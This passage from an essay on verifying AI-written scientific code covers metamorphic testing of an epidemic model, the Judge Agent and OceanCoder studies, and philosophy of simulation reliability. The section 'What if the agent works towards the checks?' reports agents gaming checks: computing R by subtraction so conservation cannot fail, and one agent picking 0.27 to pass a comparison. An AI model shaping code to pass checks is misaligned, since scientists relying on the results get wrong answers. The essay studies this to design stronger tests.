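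Or the programmer might confuse the recovery rate g with the length of an infection, 1/g, and write I/g where the equation has gI. This program passes the conservation and scaling checks. We can apply the timing relation by expressing the same disease in weekly rates, b = 2.1 and g = 0.7, and starting with one person in 1,000 infected. The faulty program puts the peak at 8.3 weeks, so doubling both rates should bring it forward to about 4.2 weeks. Instead it moves to 2.5 weeks, because doubling g halves the faulty program's recovery rate, 1/g, and people stay infected for longer.

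With daily rates, the timing relation would have missed this fault. People in the faulty program would recover at a rate of 10 per day, so infections would fall from the start. The peak would come at time zero in both runs, which satisfies the relation because half of zero is zero. The epidemiologist could still detect the fault by comparing the whole curves, since infections should fall twice as fast in the second run but would fall less than half as fast.

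The stray 0.9 passes all three checks:

| Fault | Conservation | Scaling | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division by N | passes | fails | passes |
| 1/g instead of g | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.9b instead of b | passes | passes | passes |

More runs wouldn't expose the fault, because the faulty program given b = 0.3 behaves exactly like a correct program given b = 0.27. The three relations hold for every value of b, so they hold for 0.27. The final-size equation from the first section exposes the fault because it ties the result to the actual value of b, and so requires 94% instead of 92%.

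The full model has no such equation, but the epidemiologist may know a more limited exact result. In the simple model, a few cases in a susceptible population start an epidemic only if b is larger than g. With b = 0.105 and g = 0.1, infections should rise at first, but with the stray 0.9 they fall.

The swapped contact table also passes all three checks, but a relation designed to detect the swap would catch it. Doubling the rate at which children catch the disease from adults must increase the number of children infected at the start. In the swapped program, that rate affects only adults, so the number stays the same. Chen, Cheung and Yiu meant testers to suspect a particular kind of mistake and design the next test to reveal it.

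### How many faults do such relations catch?

In *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2009) tried the method on GNLab, which simulates how genes switch one another on and off. Its input is a network in which every link has a weight between −1 and 1. They wrote ten relations and tested each on a random network and on the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. GNLab satisfied nine but violated the rule that adding a link with a weight of zero should change nothing.

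The developer had converted each weight w into a number K = 2000 − 1950|w|, where a larger K means a weaker influence. For a weight of zero, K is 2000, so the gene still has a slight influence. The code did what the developer intended, and comparing it with the formula would have revealed no mismatch. Checks of this kind also exposed the inverted scale in the bayesm sampler, because runs that should have agreed with one another differed.

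These are individual successes. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often relations catch faults, using 292 faulty versions of 12 small scientific programs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model wrote the faults. Some resembled the stray 0.9, such as one that changed a constant from 28.0 to 27.5. The researchers tested the programs with five kinds of relation, including conservation and convergence (whether the result settles as the calculation becomes finer).

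The relations caught 27.5% of the faults on average when the kind of relation matched the kind of fault, and 6.1% when it didn't. They caught none in 45 of the 60 combinations of program and kind of relation.

If 70 of 100 programs are correct, as in the earlier calculation, and the checks catch 27.5% of faulty ones, a faulty program would pass 72.5% of the time. A pass would then raise confidence from 70% to only about 76%. The detection rate for a large simulation could be quite different, since each program in the study was under two kilobytes and turned one number into another. Faults that a model writes on request also may not resemble the ones it makes by accident, and the researchers suspected that many of the catches had other causes, such as numerical tolerance. Still, a scientist who has checked a handful of relations shouldn't assume that most faults would have shown up.

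### Who can tell whether a relation is valid?

A violation proves that the program is faulty only if a correct program would satisfy the relation, and the full epidemic model can break all three relations above. If it includes a vaccination campaign with 1,000 doses a day, a correct program will fail the scaling check unless the doses are doubled along with the population. If immunity fades, the timing relation requires doubling the rate at which it fades too, and school holidays on fixed dates break that relation altogether. Conservation fails if the model includes births.

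Numerical error can also make a correct program violate a relation that holds exactly only for the underlying equations, a problem Li, Yang and colleagues describe. For example, doubling the rates but keeping the same time step makes the calculation less accurate, so the time to the peak won't be exactly half. Somebody has to choose a tolerance that allows for this error without hiding real faults.

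Whoever judges a relation therefore needs to know what the model assumes and roughly how accurate its numerical method is, but not the programming language. An epidemiologist who can't read Rust can still notice the fixed number of vaccine doses, so this check is more accessible to them than code review. The check is less useful to researchers who have asked an AI for a method from someone else's field.

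*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that the method's lasting weakness is how people get the relations, which they guess, mine from data or crowd-source. It calls optimisation, the search for the best plan under given limits, the rare field with an endless supply of provably valid relations. For example, raising a company's budget can't reduce its best possible profit, because the old plan is still available. "Rare" may be slightly too strong, since the scaling and timing relations follow from the epidemic equations in a line of algebra. But such a proof covers only the equations, and the program may contain features that aren't in them.

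Much of biology has no equations to start from. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* used metamorphic testing to check whether BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, which place sequencing reads in a genome, met several "user expectations". Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTester* that some widely used bioinformatics tools violate expected relations, which they interpret as a sign of hidden faults. But some of the expectations may be mistaken instead, and only someone who knows what the tool should do can tell. Lian and colleagues consider such relations so laborious to find that their system has a language model write a reference program instead, which brings back the risk of shared errors.

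A language model can also propose the relations, producing a long list in seconds. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this may move the bottleneck from generating relations to ensuring they are valid, and it recommends that domain experts review the proposals. There seems to be no good measurement of how many of the relations that current models propose for scientific programs are valid.

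Some proposals will run without error but be meaningless as tests. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) develops criteria for filtering these out and tries the criteria on neural networks that imitate simulations of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The possible verdicts include pass, fail, "inconclusive" and "out-of-relation-domain". An epidemic that peaks at time zero is outside the domain of the timing relation, although a simple test would record a pass.

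An agent shouldn't decide whether a relation is valid by trying it on its own program. If the agent has forgotten to divide by the population size, N, it will see that doubling the population doesn't double the infections, and it may discard the scaling relation as invalid. The epidemiologist should decide which relations hold before anyone runs the program.

### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, automates much of this process. One agent turns a scientist's description of a problem into a specification with the equations, starting conditions and required accuracy. Another writes and runs the program. A third, the Judge, checks the specification and the planned method before the run, and the output afterwards. In the main experiments, all three used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

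Before the run, the Judge checks, for example, that the units are consistent, the problem has a single stable solution, and the time steps are small enough for the method. Afterwards it checks the output for properties such as conservation, symmetry and physical limits. If something fails, the agents can redesign the program up to three times.

Yang reports that 56 of 134 problems (42%) ended in silent errors without the Judge. Most of the improvement came from the checks before the run, which examined the problem and the method and reduced the silent errors to 8. Checks on properties of the output then caught 6 of those, leaving 2 (1.5%).

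The most convincing part of the evaluation is a set of 72 problems from 12 outside scientists, who had already solved them with their own tools. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected the problems before the system attempted any. The system solved 64 of them (89%) correctly with the Judge, compared with 53% without it. Of the eight remaining runs with the Judge, two ran out of memory and only one gave a wrong answer. The Judge rejected the other five, which is much better than a wrong number for a scientist who can't check the result.

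The other 62 problems are weaker evidence. Yang used 12 of them to design the checks and constructed the remaining 50 to probe the system's limits, so a scientist should not expect the 42% and 1.5% rates in ordinary work. Yang is also the sole author and the founder of the company that develops the system, which he acknowledges as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers replicated the results, but only for the 12 development problems.

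In use, the Judge treats the specification as correct. One of its checks calculates a *residual*, which measures how far the output is from satisfying the specified equations. This could catch the stray 0.9, because the output would show S falling by 24.3 a day instead of the 27 in the earlier hand calculation. But if the agent that wrote the specification had put 0.9b into the equation, the residual would be zero.

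Yang tested that agent on 20 deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and it wrote incorrect equations for four. The paper says in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught 75%, perhaps because the agents corrected three by themselves and needed a person's help with the fourth. Users should at least read the specification, which is far shorter than the code and closer to what a scientist knows.

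The two remaining silent errors show another limit. One involved buckling, as when a column under a heavy load bends to one side. A column that bends left and one that bends right can both satisfy the equations and conserve energy, so checking these properties can't show which solution the scientist needs.

### When the checks need reference results

*Execution-Grounded Agents*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents Oracle-Guided Trajectory Search, a method that uses checks to choose among programs. A model writes several candidates, and the method runs them and continues from the one with the most informative results. The checks test for crashes, numbers outside a tolerance, and violations of known properties. On 50 scientific coding tasks, the method raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-70b, an old model by 2026 standards, from 58% to 84%.

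Checking whether a number is within a tolerance requires an expected number. On a problem that nobody has solved, the search would have only crashes and known properties to guide it, so the 84% may not hold for such a problem. That figure also depends on who wrote and checked the oracles for the 50 tasks. If the same oracles guided the search and decided which programs passed, a mistake in one of them would raise the score of a wrong program.

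In *OceanCoder*, Xue, He and colleagues (2026) rely even more heavily on reference results. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write programs for OrcaFlex, which simulates equipment such as mooring lines and undersea pipelines. Their checks compare the simulated equipment with the task description, confirm that the analysis finished, and compare the results with those of a reference program.

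One program simulated the lowering of a 65-tonne load to the seabed. The task specified lines 70 mm thick, but the program used 55 mm and also changed their weight and stiffness. It ran to the end but overestimated the peak force on the seabed by 37%. Like the epidemic program with 0.9b, it was a consistent simulation of a different system. Checking it against the laws of physics therefore couldn't reveal the mistake, but comparing it with the task description did.

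Xue and colleagues inspected 100 programs by hand and found 52 of them wrong, including 22 that had run to the end. The automatic checks agreed with the inspection in all 100 cases, which is good evidence that they work on tasks with a reference solution. An engineer with a new design has no reference solution, but could still compare the equipment in the simulation with the design. This comparison would have caught 16 of the 22 wrong programs that ran to the end. The other six had the right equipment but gave the wrong result, for instance a force of +607 kilonewtons instead of −607.

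### What if the agent works towards the checks?

Suppose the epidemiologist tells an agent that S + I + R must always equal N. The agent can guarantee this by calculating R as N − S − I. People also write programs this way, and it isn't wrong in itself, but the conservation check can no longer fail. If the program loses travellers between districts, it counts them as recovered. An agent can end up here without intending to cheat, by changing the program until the check passes, as Nguyen's agent did when it settled on 0.27.

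OceanCoder's training rewarded the model for passing the checks. A program scored 0 if its code was invalid, 0.1 if it failed to run properly, 0.4 if it ran but failed the engineering checks, and 1 if it passed everything. This raised the model's completion rate on 665 test tasks from 46.8% to 51.4%. Rewarding only a complete pass had no such effect, partly because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero.

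The same engineering checks determined which test tasks counted as complete. The programs that Xue and colleagues inspected by hand predated the reward training, so the perfect agreement doesn't show whether the checks are equally reliable for a model that has learned to pass them. They may well be, since it is hard to match several reference results by accident. A model trained only on conservation and symmetry checks could pass much more easily with a wrong program.

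Yang's 72 problems provide a better test because the answers were checked against the scientists' own results, which the agents didn't optimise against. Only one wrong answer got through, so a few rounds of redesign don't seem to have produced many programs that merely satisfied the Judge. But three rounds is a weaker test than the 33 sessions in which Nguyen's agent kept adjusting the wrong design.

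The epidemiologist can make this problem less likely by keeping some relations secret until the agent has finished. The secret relations should cover other properties, such as the timing of the peak or the b = g threshold. Testing a relation the agent already knows on new inputs is not enough, because a program that calculates R by subtraction passes the conservation check on every input. If the program fails a secret relation and the epidemiologist tells the agent why, the agent can write the next version to satisfy that relation, so that version needs to be tested against one the agent hasn't seen.

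## When is a scientist justified in relying on such a program?

A program that passes even the secret checks may still contain a fault they don't detect, and the epidemiologist has to decide whether to publish its result. Philosophers of science were debating a similar decision about computer simulations long before AI could write them. They disagree about whether scientists need to understand how a program reached its result or only need good reason to think it usually gets such results right.

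### More steps than anyone can follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limitations make that knowledge impossible. Suppose the full epidemic program has 16 age groups in each of 400 districts and updates them hourly for a year. The contact rates alone would require almost 900 million multiplications, and a person checking one per second without a break would need 28 years.

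An epidemiologist who wrote every line of a program still can't follow its 900 million multiplications. This essential opacity is therefore no reason to trust a person's program more than an agent's. An AI-written program can also be opaque in a milder way, because the epidemiologist may not know what the code says, but a colleague who reads Rust could explain it.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements matter. The epidemiologist can look at all 365 elements if each is one day of the simulated epidemic, but if each is a single multiplication, perhaps nobody needs to know them, just as scientists can use an instrument without knowing much about how it works. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that measure, an AI-written program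 is usually more opaque to the epidemiologist than one they wrote themselves, and a slow, readable version makes it less opaque.

### More paths than anyone can test

Programs often do one of two things depending on a condition, such as whether schools are open that day. Each of these branches can double the number of paths through the program, so 100 branches allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that real programs have about one branch in every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program can have that many paths. Testing them all at one per second would take trillions of times the age of the universe.

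They put the longest program that anyone could test completely at about 300 lines, which they think would take five to ten years. (Thirty branches actually allow about a billion paths, or 34 years of testing, so the limit is nearer 280 lines. The argument survives the correction.)

Neither a person nor an agent can test every path of a 20,000-line epidemic program. Automating the tests doesn't remove this limit, and Symons and Horner add that a program that tests other programs needs testing too. But the argument applies no matter who wrote the code, whether it is a health ministry's old Fortran or an agent's new Rust.

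It also has little to do with faults like the stray 0.9. Every run executes that line, so the first test reaches the fault, but the tester notices only if they know the answer should be 94%. Symons and Horner define a test case as including its expected output, so their imaginary tester has an oracle for all 10³⁰ paths.

Symons and Horner argue that statistics can't make up for the missing tests, because the sample a tester would need grows exponentially with the number of paths. This seems too pessimistic, since a tester can sample inputs instead of paths. A program that fails on at least 0.1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of handling 3,000 randomly chosen inputs without a failure, however many paths it has. In a reply to critics, Symons and Horner say they mean only that no known method works for software in general, which doesn't rule out sampling inputs in a particular case. For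 the epidemiologist, the harder problem is knowing whether each of the 3,000 outputs is right.

### Relying on a process that works

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that nobody can follow all the steps of a simulation and argue that nobody needs to. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gave the example of an espresso machine, where one good cup makes the next likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but may just be luck if it isn't. Similarly, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

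Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. If an agent finished the epidemic program yesterday, only verification could already provide strong evidence.

Verification doesn't require a program to have a long history. In an afternoon, the epidemiologist can halve the time step, run the simple case that should give 94%, and calculate the 27 new infections by hand. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the stronger evidence because mathematics supports them, but they lose that support if the agent took its expected outputs from the code. Validation also needs measurements, which the epidemiologist may not have. Beisbart points out that validation doesn't really solve the problem of opacity as Durán and Formanek define it, because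 a match with the real world doesn't show that the program solved its equations correctly. For example, the faulty epidemic program matched real cases once somebody had fitted b to them.

Robustness analysis means checking whether models with different structures give the same result. Durán and Formanek's example is a study by Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways. One model represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated the people in each area as mixing evenly. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5–10% more of the population would be affected. Differences of that size would hide the stray 0.9, which lowers the final share by less than 3%. An agent could write both models in a day, but the models may share errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between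 models from two research groups.

The history of implementations is the weakest source for this program, because the program has no track record. If the agent used a standard method for solving the equations, decades of successful use are evidence for the method but not for the agent's version of it. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field can fail in another. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number representing its horizontal velocity became too large for the space the program allowed. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

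The agent's record isn't a good substitute. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability can't by itself justify relying on deep-learning models, which include language models. The epidemic program is ordinary code, but "this agent usually writes correct programs" is a claim about a language model.

That leaves expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek call rather weak by itself. They count a scientist who knows the theory but not the code as an expert on the simulation, so the epidemiologist qualifies. Experts supply the assumptions and say what range of results is acceptable, but 92% is well within any range the epidemiologist would give.

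Durán (2026) gives a later version of the view in *Beyond Transparency*, which adds social evidence such as debate among scientists and replication of results. A program written yesterday has had neither. Durán also says that reliability is a tendency and not just a record of past results, so a new program can be reliable from its first run, but the epidemiologist still needs a way to find out whether it is.

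### Who counts the correct results?

The most serious difficulty for computational reliabilism in the cases discussed here is that nobody can measure how often a program gives correct results without an oracle, a way to recognise which results are correct. An espresso machine is easier to assess because people can taste the coffee.

Goldman's original theory avoids the difficulty because it requires only that the process be reliable, not that anyone know it is. This doesn't help the epidemiologist, who wants to know whether to publish. Durán and Formanek therefore add that scientists who call a verification method reliable must give reasons. But those reasons rest on other methods, which need reasons too, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

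In practice, the chain of justification often ends somewhere reasonably solid. The epidemiologist might trust the program because it passed a set of tests, trust the tests because they caught a deliberately swapped contact table, and know from a hand calculation, which anyone can check, that they should catch it. But the result that the epidemiologist wants to publish comes from the full model. Relying on that result requires assuming that the program is as reliable on the full model, where nobody can check its output, as it is on the small calculation.

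That assumption can easily be false. The stray 0.9 does little harm when b is 0.3, but when b is 0.15 the program gives 47% instead of 58%. Durán allows for this by saying a program may be reliable only "locally". His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose output matched local doctors' judgement in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark, despite its success in the United States.

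Reliability also depends on which process we consider, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Claude Opus 5 solved about half the tasks in SWE-bench Science, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got nearly nine in ten of MMSciCode's functions right. The epidemic program resembles some tasks in both benchmarks, but neither was designed to show which figure applies to it.

Durán's 2025 paper discusses another objection that Humphreys raised later: a process that is nearly always right can still make an error so serious that people should stop relying on it. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the sources of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that scientists should then suspend or revise their trust. He argues that formal verification of Ariane 5's reused software would have found the fault. This seems right, but evidence of reliability is normally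 missing for a new program.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) questions whether anyone can assess an artefact's reliability without considering its contents. The stray 0.9 supports that doubt, because someone reading the code can find it in seconds and much of the external evidence does not reveal it.

A more modest version of the view avoids some of these problems. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that a reliable process gives its user "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs in acting and deliberating further. New evidence can overturn these reasons. The epidemiologist could use the 92% to decide what to check next, before they have enough evidence to publish it.

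### Have scientists always done this?

Scientists already rely on instruments and software libraries that they have never examined, so perhaps AI-written code raises no new problem. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss similarly argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Durán's account also fits this view, since it describes teams that build programs from modules other people wrote and analyse data with techniques other people validated.

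Scientists have reasons to rely on other people's instruments and software that don't apply to a program an AI has just written. Durán says that a microscope is reliable partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, and partly because a community can accept or reject what an observer reports. A popular software library has thousands of users, some of whom read the code and report faults.

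AI didn't create the problem. For decades, scientists have published results from graduate students' new scripts, which also have one author, one user and few tests. A defender can compare the AI-written program with these scripts, but their long use doesn't show that scientists were right to rely on them. Chang's group, for example, relied on its own in-house program and had to retract five papers.

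### Is AI-written code worse placed?

Others may think that a program written by an AI agent deserves less trust than one written by a student. It may have no users to notice faults, no author who can explain and take responsibility for it, and no checks from outside the process that produced it.

These advantages don't always help human-written programs much. The Willoughby–Hoye scripts were public for five years before anyone reported the fault in them. The nine seismic packages had users, known developers and quality systems, and still produced different images of the same rock. A laboratory can also supply what an agent's program lacks by publishing the code, naming a scientist who takes responsibility for the result, and asking someone outside the project to test the program. Agents have even made it much easier to check a program by writing a second version of it.

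So the objection applies to a common way of using AI-written code, not to all such code. It still matters for a scientist who has only the agent's program and its claim that the program works, because that scientist has less evidence than one whose colleague wrote the program and can explain every line.

### Does only the severity of the tests matter?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim is well supported only if it has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have exposed a mistake if there had been one. A test that takes its expected value of 24.3 from the faulty code is not severe at all, because the code will match it despite the mistake. Taking the expected value of 27 from the equation makes the test severe, at least for that line of code. On this view, the epidemiologist should judge the program by what its tests would have caught, regardless of who wrote it.

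*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) makes a related proposal, drawing on Karl Popper's idea that scientific claims must face tests that could prove them wrong. Fa and Culjak argue that agents should look for ways a claim can fail instead of building the best case for it. Serious attempts to refute a result used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attack one just as easily. They therefore want every claim from an agent's data analysis to come with the best attempt to refute it. They also suggest that reviewers use agents to try to refute a paper's main claim.

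To show why this is needed, they gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no connection. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first agent estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D went with a score 0.0045 points lower on a depression questionnaire, a statistically significant result. The second estimated a score 0.0005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent had mainly found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect. A reader who saw only one of the two conclusions would still be misled.

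An epidemic program can run, pass its tests and satisfy its user while giving the wrong answer. Fa and Culjak are therefore too optimistic about much scientific software when they contrast it with data analysis because they think specifications, tests and users quickly expose incorrect programs. Scientists need to try to refute the code as well as the analysis.

Two objections to relying on severity alone are harder to answer. First, the epidemiologist can't know how severe a test is without knowing which faults are likely. Planting faults gives an estimate, but only for the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. Second, the way a program was written affects how severe its tests are. A comparison with CLASS-PT would normally have been a demanding test for CLAX-PT, but it became a weak one once the agent had chosen 0.27 to pass it. A defender of the severity view can accept this and require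 tests that the agent hasn't seen, but must then also ask how the code was written.

The formula from the section on AI-written tests shows when a program's origin matters, since the share of programs that are correct before testing may depend on who or what wrote them. With invented numbers, confidence after a passed test is as follows:

| Correct before testing | Weak test (80% of faulty programs pass) | Severe test (1% pass) |
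|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 45% | 98.5% |

The author's competence makes a large difference when the test is weak, but hardly any when it is severe. Mayo doesn't think scientists need to assign such probabilities to claims, but the table shows why severity is the better guide when severe tests are available, and why the worries about authorship still apply when they are not.

### A translation and a new simulation

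Suppose an AI agent translates the health ministry's old Fortran program into Python. Someone who thinks AI-written software raises no new problem would trust the translation as much as they trusted the original, provided that the results match. Someone worried that such software lacks users and authors can find some reassurance in the original's long record, but that record is evidence for the translation only where somebody has compared the two programs.

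The severity view is the most useful here because a severe test is easy to arrange. The old program can act as the oracle for whether the translation behaves the same way. The epidemiologist runs both programs on 3,000 random inputs that the agent hasn't seen. If they always agree within the tolerance, the epidemiologist has good evidence that they disagree on less than 0.1% of such inputs. This evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of input, as Ariane 5 showed. If the ministry plans to use the program for a disease that spreads much faster, the random inputs need to include diseases like that.

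But the comparison doesn't test whether the old program was right, so the epidemiologist is justified only in telling the ministry that it can switch to the new program without changing its results. Whether the ministry should trust those results still depends on the evidence for the old program.

Suppose the ministry wants to know how many infections it would prevent by closing schools for 45 days during the next epidemic. Nobody can measure this, because the same epidemic can't happen both with and without the closure. An agent writes a new simulation, which estimates 200,000. Anyone who would have published this number if it came from a student's new script has no obvious reason to reject it because it came from an agent's. Someone worried about who wrote the program would wait until other people had examined it.

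The epidemiologist can divide the result into claims and test each one. Closing schools for zero days must change nothing, and closing them for the whole epidemic must give the same result as deleting all school contacts from the start. A program that sends children home but lets teachers go on infecting one another at school would fail the second check. A program that rounds closures down to whole weeks, and so treats 45 days as 42, would pass both checks if the simulation lasts an exact number of weeks. The epidemiologist can catch this error by extending the closure from 42 to 45 days and seeing whether the result changes.

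Enough checks of this kind could justify the epidemiologist in saying that the program probably calculates what the model implies, but not in promising the ministry 200,000 fewer infections. The model may assume that children who are not at school stay at home. If they meet at the playground instead, even a program with no faults will give the wrong number.
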